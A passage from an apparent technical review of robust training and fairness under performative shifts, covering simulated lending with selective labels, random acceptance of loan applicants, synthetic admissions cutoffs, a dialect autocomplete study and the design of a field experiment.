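In practice the robust models settled. Eventually, deploying a new model raised its loss by less than 0.0001 over its loss on the training data. The simulation probably doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, which would allow only a very weak response because the strong convexity comes from a penalty of only 0.01 on the parameters. The gap between the groups was the difference in their average predicted chance of repayment, not in their acceptance rates. If everyone in a group has a predicted chance of 55 percent, they all get loans, but in a group split evenly between 90 and 20 percent, which has the same average, only half do.

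These results assume that the lender knows the smoothness constant $L$, which was 0.15. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran the method with wrong values:

| Error in $L$ | Distance to the stable point | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| −25% | 0.187 | 0.336 |
| None | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| +25% | 0.241 | 0.336 |
| +50% | 0.282 | 0.336 |

Underestimating $L$ brought the models closer to the stable point because it narrowed the bounds. The true $L$ reflects the steepest change anywhere, so a smaller value can still give valid bounds for most applicants. But the guarantee no longer holds, and in another population the bounds could exclude the true value for many people. The risk was the same to three decimal places in every case, so the differences in distance from the stable point had little practical effect here.

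### Accepting some applicants at random

A bank cannot estimate $L$ from accepted applicants alone. Suppose it accepts only applicants who score above 60, and the repayment rate is 90 percent at every score in that range. Below 60, the rate might fall gently or drop to 20 percent within a few points. Both possibilities fit the bank's records equally well. An expert could supply a cautious upper limit on $L$, or the bank could estimate it by accepting some applicants regardless of their scores.

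Valdrighi and colleagues simulated such random acceptance. They assumed that repayment follows a logistic curve and calculated an upper limit on $L$ with 95 percent confidence. The true value was 0.15. The limit averaged 0.457 with 200 random acceptances, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. Using 0.287 in the lending simulation raised the risk by only 0.001, although the distance to the stable point grew to 0.363. The assumed curve differed slightly from the simulation's, so the limit was approximate and not guaranteed to hold.

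Accepting applicants at random can be expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66 percent of these loans, compared with 39 percent of the loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. At the normal rate, borrowers would have fallen that far behind on about 530 fewer of the randomly approved loans.

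Selection alone cannot explain the difference. Monedo accepted 39,579 applications in the normal way and rejected 18,047. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the bad rate among all these applicants would have been 58 percent. The random sample must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in when the applications arrived.

Random acceptances also allow a more accurate test of a model, because tests on normally accepted people make it look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues used their randomly accepted sample to check a cheaper test. This test randomly assigns outcomes to rejected applicants, with probabilities based on their earlier risk scores, and measures the model's performance on everyone. It repeats this many times and averages the results. They estimate that using this test to choose the acceptance rate would raise profit by about 8 percent, and they consider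 better testing more promising than reject inference.

A lender can reduce the cost of experimenting by doing it only on applicants near the cutoff. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) simulated ten quarters of lending in which the lender approved some applicants from an uncertain middle range. In different versions, the lender chose them at random, favored those with a higher predicted chance of repayment, or chose among those whose prediction was too imprecise to place them on either side of the cutoff. The three versions performed similarly, but none gives information about people far below the cutoff, where the bounds on repayment are widest.

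Lee and colleagues also warn that random decisions may be unlawful in areas such as credit and employment, and that customers may find them unfair. The benefits can take time to appear. In an earlier simulation by Kilbertus and colleagues, policies with some randomness overtook a fixed rule only after 50 rounds. A borrower who gets a loan by chance and defaults may also end up with a worse credit record than if they had been rejected.

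Without some exploration, however, a lender may be unable to see that it is treating groups unequally. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider equality of opportunity, which is equalized odds applied only to people who would repay. A lender that checks only accepted people always finds a gap of zero between groups, because all of them were accepted.

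Filling in missing outcomes with predictions can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the predictions understate repayment by 10 percentage points among rejected people in both groups, and the lender rejects 60 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. The estimated repayment rate is then 6 points too low for B and 2 points too low for A, which makes B look 4 points worse relative to A than it is.

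Their method gives applicants varying chances of acceptance and penalizes policies under which accepted and rejected people differ too much. In simulated lending, it had an average gap in opportunity of 0.03, compared with 0.38 for a lender that pursued only profit. Three existing fairness methods that measured the gap among accepted people had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. The lender's funds grew from 1,000 to 1,246 under the new method, compared with 1,625 when it pursued only profit. A version that always rejected applicants with less than a 25 percent chance of acceptance had a gap of 0.05 and ended with funds of 1,326. These policies learned from 500,000 simulated decisions, about 50 times the number of applications in the German bank's records.

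## Measured effects on fairness and accuracy

In the lending simulation, fairer policies left the lender with less money than a policy that pursued only profit. Robust training might avoid such a loss, but the claim that it improves both fairness and accuracy can mean three things. In a joint gain, accuracy rises both overall and for the worst-off group. In a trade-off, the gap between groups narrows but overall accuracy falls. In a long-run gain, a fairer system may be less accurate at first but improves later because it keeps more of its users.

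### One cutoff for two groups

Peet-Pare and colleagues built a synthetic population that helps explain when each of these is possible. Each person has ten features and is qualified if the total of those features is above their own group's average, so half of each group is qualified. The average total is 10 for the majority, which makes up 80 percent of the population, and 8 for the minority. The standard deviation is 1 in both groups. They had college admissions and hiring in mind, where members of an underprivileged group may look less qualified on paper than they are.

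A linear classifier that adds up the features without knowing anyone's group has to apply one cutoff to everybody. (It could also weight the features unequally, which changes the figures below only slightly.)

| Cutoff | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66% | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 100% | 52% | 90% |
| 9.5 | 81% | 57% | 76% |
| 9 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 8 | 52% | 100% | 62% |

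A cutoff of 10 gives the best overall accuracy. From there, accuracy for the minority can rise only if accuracy for the majority falls by much more. Lowering the cutoff to 9.5 reduces accuracy for the majority by 19 percentage points and raises it for the minority by 4. The majority is affected more because 10 lies in the middle of its totals, where there are many people, but far out in the upper tail of the minority's, where there are few.

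Accuracy can rise for both groups if the cutoff starts above 10. Suppose a college expects coaching to raise every applicant's total by 1 and sets its cutoff at 11, but the totals stay the same. If it had allowed for a weaker response and chosen 10.5, accuracy would have been 81 percent instead of 66 for the majority, and 51 percent instead of 50 for the minority. Both groups would have gained because overestimating the response hurt both, but the accuracy gap between them would have grown from 16 to 30 percentage points.

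More information can also improve both accuracy and fairness. A college that knows each applicant's group can judge everyone correctly by using a cutoff of 10 for the majority and 8 for the minority. Robust training only changes which model the college chooses from those it already has, without supplying such information.

A compromise between the groups produces opposite errors in them, as in Jin and colleagues' example with cutoffs. *Beyond Static Classification* (Peet-Paré, 2022), a master's thesis on the same experiments, also points this out. At a cutoff of 9, the college accepts every qualified member of the majority but rejects 68 percent of the qualified members of the minority.

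### When keeping people helps the model

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a long-run gain. With 800 majority applicants, 200 minority applicants and a cutoff of 10, the college judges 905 of the 1,000 correctly. If the minority stops applying, it judges all of the remaining 800 correctly. Its accuracy rises from 90.5 to 100 percent, but it makes 105 fewer correct decisions. An institution therefore has to count the people who left when it assesses whether keeping them is worthwhile.

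Keeping minority applicants improves the model only if the model can use the extra records. More records can't make a single cutoff fit both groups, but they can improve separate cutoffs. If the college sets a group's cutoff at the average total of $n$ past applicants from that group, sampling error lowers the group's accuracy by about $32/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. The loss is 6.4 points with 25 applicants and 3.2 with 100, so a small group benefits a good deal from keeping its members. The extra records don't help the majority unless the groups share some part of the model that those records improve.

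De Pasquale and colleagues expect fairer recommendations to bring long-term benefits. These benefits depend on how people behave over months or years, so an experiment that scores a model once cannot detect them.

### Robust retraining with a minority of one fifth

Peet-Pare and colleagues used their synthetic population to compare ordinary retraining with robust retraining. In each round they trained a logistic regression on 1,200 people, who could then shift five of their ten features in response to the model's weights. The robust version used a chi-square set with a fixed radius and no group labels. After 30 rounds, accuracy on the data that people produced in response to the model was as follows:

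| Response strength | Retraining | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 0.893 | 0.540 | 0.834 |
| 0.01 | Robust | 0.687 | 0.670 | 0.684 |
| 0.25 | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.540 | 0.837 |
| 0.25 | Robust | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.701 |
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.540 | 0.838 |
| 0.5 | Robust | 0.738 | 0.660 | 0.725 |

At a response strength of 0.01, robust retraining cut the accuracy gap between majority and minority members from 35 points to under 2 and raised minority accuracy by 13 points, but it lowered overall accuracy by 15 points. The overall figures fit samples of 1,000 majority and 200 minority members, slightly more uneven than the stated 80 to 20 split. If so, the robust model judged 26 more minority members correctly and 206 fewer majority members. With stronger responses, overall accuracy fell less, but the gaps were wider, at 5 and 8 points.

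The tables give no error bars, but with 200 people in the minority, each accuracy figure for that group has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points. The rise from 0.540 to 0.670 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.670 and 0.660 amounts to only two people.

Peet-Pare and colleagues measured accuracy after people responded to the model, over many rounds. At a strength of 0.5, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply when people first responded, then quickly recovered to about 84 percent. Ordinary retraining did not fully converge at any strength, and robust retraining converged only at 0.01, but both stayed close to a single point at all three strengths in the table. Neither method settled at a strength of 10, and the paper omits the accuracy figures for that strength.

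Everyone's features shift by the same amount, as in the credit simulations, and a linear model can cancel that shift by moving its cutoff. The experiment therefore mostly tests how one model divides its errors between two groups. The test would be harder if majority applicants could change more features than minority applicants.

The ordinary model is also a weak baseline. Its accuracy of 89 percent for the majority and 54 percent for the minority is about what a cutoff of 9.7 would give. A cutoff of 10 would classify about 92 percent of such a sample correctly, compared with 83 percent for ordinary retraining, and would lower the minority's accuracy by only 2 points. Logistic regression does not arrive at this cutoff because it minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of errors.

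Peet-Paré calls the experiments a proof of concept and does not claim they show that robust training is the better way to get fair models. He also notes that in this framework people respond to a model's parameters, not to the losses they suffer. Nobody leaves because of bad predictions, so the experiments could not have produced a long-run gain.

### The minority's share and the cost

How much robust training hurts overall performance depends heavily on the size of the minority. Peet-Pare and colleagues showed this by testing a fixed loss cut-off on three splits. The cut-off balanced the groups at 80 to 20 but favored the minority at 60 to 40. The data had only two features, and the test did not include people responding to the model.

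| Minority share | Training | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ordinary | 0.797 | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| 40% | Robust | 0.665 | 0.869 | 0.747 |
| 20% | Ordinary | 0.907 | 0.652 | 0.856 |
| 20% | Robust | 0.751 | 0.744 | 0.750 |
| 5% | Ordinary | 0.966 | 0.592 | 0.948 |
| 5% | Robust | 0.780 | 0.766 | 0.780 |

When the minority made up 5 percent of the population, minority accuracy rose by 17 points and overall accuracy fell by 17. Nearly everyone was in the majority in this case, so overall accuracy fell by almost as much as the majority's accuracy did. When the minority made up 40 percent, minority accuracy also rose by 17 points, but overall accuracy fell by only 1 point.

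That small drop in overall accuracy is misleading, because the majority became the worst-off group. The lowest accuracy of any group fell from 70.1 to 66.5 percent, and the gap between groups grew from 10 to 20 points. Robust training is meant to protect whichever group does worst, so it failed here. A team that looked only at minority accuracy and overall accuracy would have missed this failure, because minority accuracy rose a lot and overall accuracy barely fell.

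### Tilting toward a four-fifths target

Xue and Sun tested their tilted method, which gives extra weight to records with high losses, on almost the same population. They used 12,500 records and a response strength of 0.5, and gave the method exact information about the response. As they increased the tilt, the gap in performative risk between the groups narrowed, but the risk for the whole population rose. The accuracy gap also narrowed, and overall accuracy fell.

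The rise in population risk was inevitable because, with no tilt, the method finds the performative optimum, and no other model can have a lower average loss. Peet-Pare and colleagues compared robust training with ordinary retraining, which can miss the optimum, so a fairer model in their experiment could in principle also have had a lower average loss.

To choose the tilt, Xue and Sun borrowed from American employment guidelines, under which a hiring rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination. They applied the ratio to losses and required the minority's risk to be at most 25 percent higher than the majority's. If the majority's average loss is 0.60, for example, the minority's may be at most 0.75. They looked for the tilt that met this requirement with the lowest population risk. They estimated the risks from 125 additional people whose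 group they knew, and the tilts they chose came reasonably close to the target.

A sample of 125 contains about 25 members of the minority. If the model judged 66 percent of the minority correctly, an estimate of that accuracy from 25 people would have a standard error of 9 percentage points, and estimates of the minority's average loss are similarly rough. An institution that used so few people could easily miss the target in either direction.

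This target is also very different from the original rule, which concerns who gets hired. In this population, the two groups are equally qualified, and a cutoff of 9 gives both an accuracy of 66 percent. But it accepts 84 percent of the majority and 16 percent of the minority, so the minority's acceptance rate is less than a fifth of the majority's.

The method used the exact response, so the experiment does not show how groups fare when an institution misjudges how people will respond. Xue and Sun's credit experiments varied the true response but did not divide applicants into groups. Both they and Peet-Pare and colleagues describe the credit data as lacking demographic features, but Jin and colleagues divided applicants in the same public dataset by age. Researchers could use the same division to test whether protection against a misjudged response produces a joint gain or helps one age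 group at the expense of another.

### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues tested robust training with real people, using a tool that suggests the next word as someone types. They built it from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Earlier researchers had identified the dialects by estimating the demographic group of each tweet's writer. The models were bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. The team trained five ordinary and five robust models, with African-American English making up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent of the tweets.

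Hashimoto and colleagues then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, using an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one of the ten models. Each combination of dialect and model had 50 workers, for 1,000 responses in total. Afterwards, the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers counted a yes as staying.

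The study had only one round with real people, because running the whole loop online would have been too expensive. The researchers fitted curves to the survey results to estimate satisfaction and retention for every possible mix of dialects. They used these curves in their equation for group sizes to simulate how the user population would change over time.

In this simulation, robust training raised the median satisfaction of the minority, users of African-American English, from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention among users of Standard American English fell slightly. With a constant number of newcomers per round, the higher retention would eventually double the size of the minority, because a group that keeps 70 percent of its members each round levels off at 3.3 times the number of newcomers, and a group that keeps 85 percent levels off at 6.7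 times.

This supports the part of the claim of a long-run gain that says more people would stay, but it does not show that their staying improves the tool. All ten models were trained on the same total number of tweets, so the simulation changes the mix of dialects but doesn't give a model more data when more people stay. Hashimoto and colleagues also don't report how accurately the models predicted words for each dialect.

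User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. Under robust training, minority users were more satisfied than majority users, which Hashimoto and colleagues had not expected. The workers' comments suggested that people valued a correctly completed slang word more than a correctly completed common word, whereas the training loss counts both equally. According to the paper's appendix, the satisfaction score came from a question about how happy workers were with the task as a whole. A separate question about the suggestions was used only to catch careless answers.

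The meaning of retention is also uncertain. The researchers assigned the dialects, so a worker who retyped tweets in African-American English may not normally write in it, yet the retention question was about the worker's own writing. Workers also answered it after a single session of paid work and had no chance to return, so their answers measured only intention.

Chance may account for some of the difference. With 50 workers per combination, a retention rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 6 points. Fitting curves across the five mixes reduces this error, but the paper's error bars cover only the middle half of the resampled results.

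Finally, the models are old and simple. A bigram model gives the same suggestions after a given word regardless of the rest of the sentence, so the dialects have to share the same few suggestions. A modern language model can recognize a dialect from the preceding sentences and adapt to it. This would make a joint gain easier, for the same reason that separate cutoffs do in the admissions example. The size of the 2018 improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much robust training would improve a current system.

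### Comparisons with stronger alternatives

Both synthetic experiments and the autocomplete study compare robust training with methods that minimize average loss. These comparisons show that robust training changes who bears the errors, but they can't show that it is the best way to do so, because an institution that knows something about the groups has other options.

Xue and Sun's calibration sample, for example, contains about 100 people from the majority and 25 from the minority, with their group labels. A college could use it to estimate each group's average total and set that group's cutoff at the average. By the earlier formula, the college would then judge about 97 percent of the majority and 94 percent of the minority correctly, far more than any single cutoff can achieve for both. This assumes the college knows that qualification depends on a person's total relative to their group.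 The college would also need to know every applicant's group when it decides, while the tilted method needs group labels only for the 125 people in the sample. Separate cutoffs are not an option where the law forbids using group membership in decisions.

Another useful comparison would be with a fairness term that uses group labels during training but not in decisions. Jin and colleagues' terms also narrowed the gap in simulations, but a direct comparison would have to use the same population and the same response to the model, and match the methods on overall accuracy. Otherwise, one method may look fairer only because it used a stronger setting.

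### Shifts with outside causes

Some recent results on changing data look more favorable, but the model does not cause the changes they study. Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026), in *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, judge each model by a range, from the average of its lowest losses to the average of its highest. On shifted data, models trained this way were more robust than ordinary ones, varied less from test to test, and remained competitive in accuracy.

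In a test on an outside shift, an ordinary model has not been trained on the shifted data. Under repeated retraining, it trains on the latest data in every round and has already adapted to much of the shift. Robust training then has less room to improve overall accuracy, so a good result on an outside shift doesn't carry over to repeated retraining.

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) consider a fixed model in a population whose group shares may change. In one of their examples, a model gives positive predictions to 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. As the second group's share of the population grows from 0 to 100 percent, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80 to 40 percent. If both groups had the same rate, the overall rate would stay constant. Their training method limits this variation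 for every possible mix of groups, so the institution does not have to predict the future mix.

The guarantee holds only if the distribution of records within each group stays the same. So it could still apply when people leave because of the model, as long as those who leave are typical of their group. It would not apply if applicants changed their features, or if the most poorly served members of a group left first. Since the guarantee covers a fixed model, an institution would have to impose the requirement again each time it retrained.

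### Testing the long-run claim in the field

To measure the long-run gain, a field experiment would have to use separate populations for ordinary and robust training. If a platform split its users at random but retrained both models on everyone's records, the records of users who stayed because of the robust model would improve the ordinary model too. The platform could largely avoid this by assigning each region to one method and retraining each model only on records from its own regions.

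To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in minority retention from 70 to 75 percent, the experiment would also need about 1,250 minority users under each method. If the minority makes up 5 percent of users, each method would need 25,000 users. People in the same region tend to behave alike, which raises the number further. With 250 minority users in each region and a correlation of 0.01 between users of the same region, the experiment would need about 18 regions per method.

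Besides retention, the platform would have to measure each group's accuracy after people had responded, counting the users it had lost as well as those who stayed. A lending platform would also need some outcomes for rejected applicants, because the fraud models that learned from their own rejections appeared much more accurate than they were. Repeating these measurements over several rounds of retraining would show whether the robust model eventually became more accurate than the ordinary one, and for which groups.
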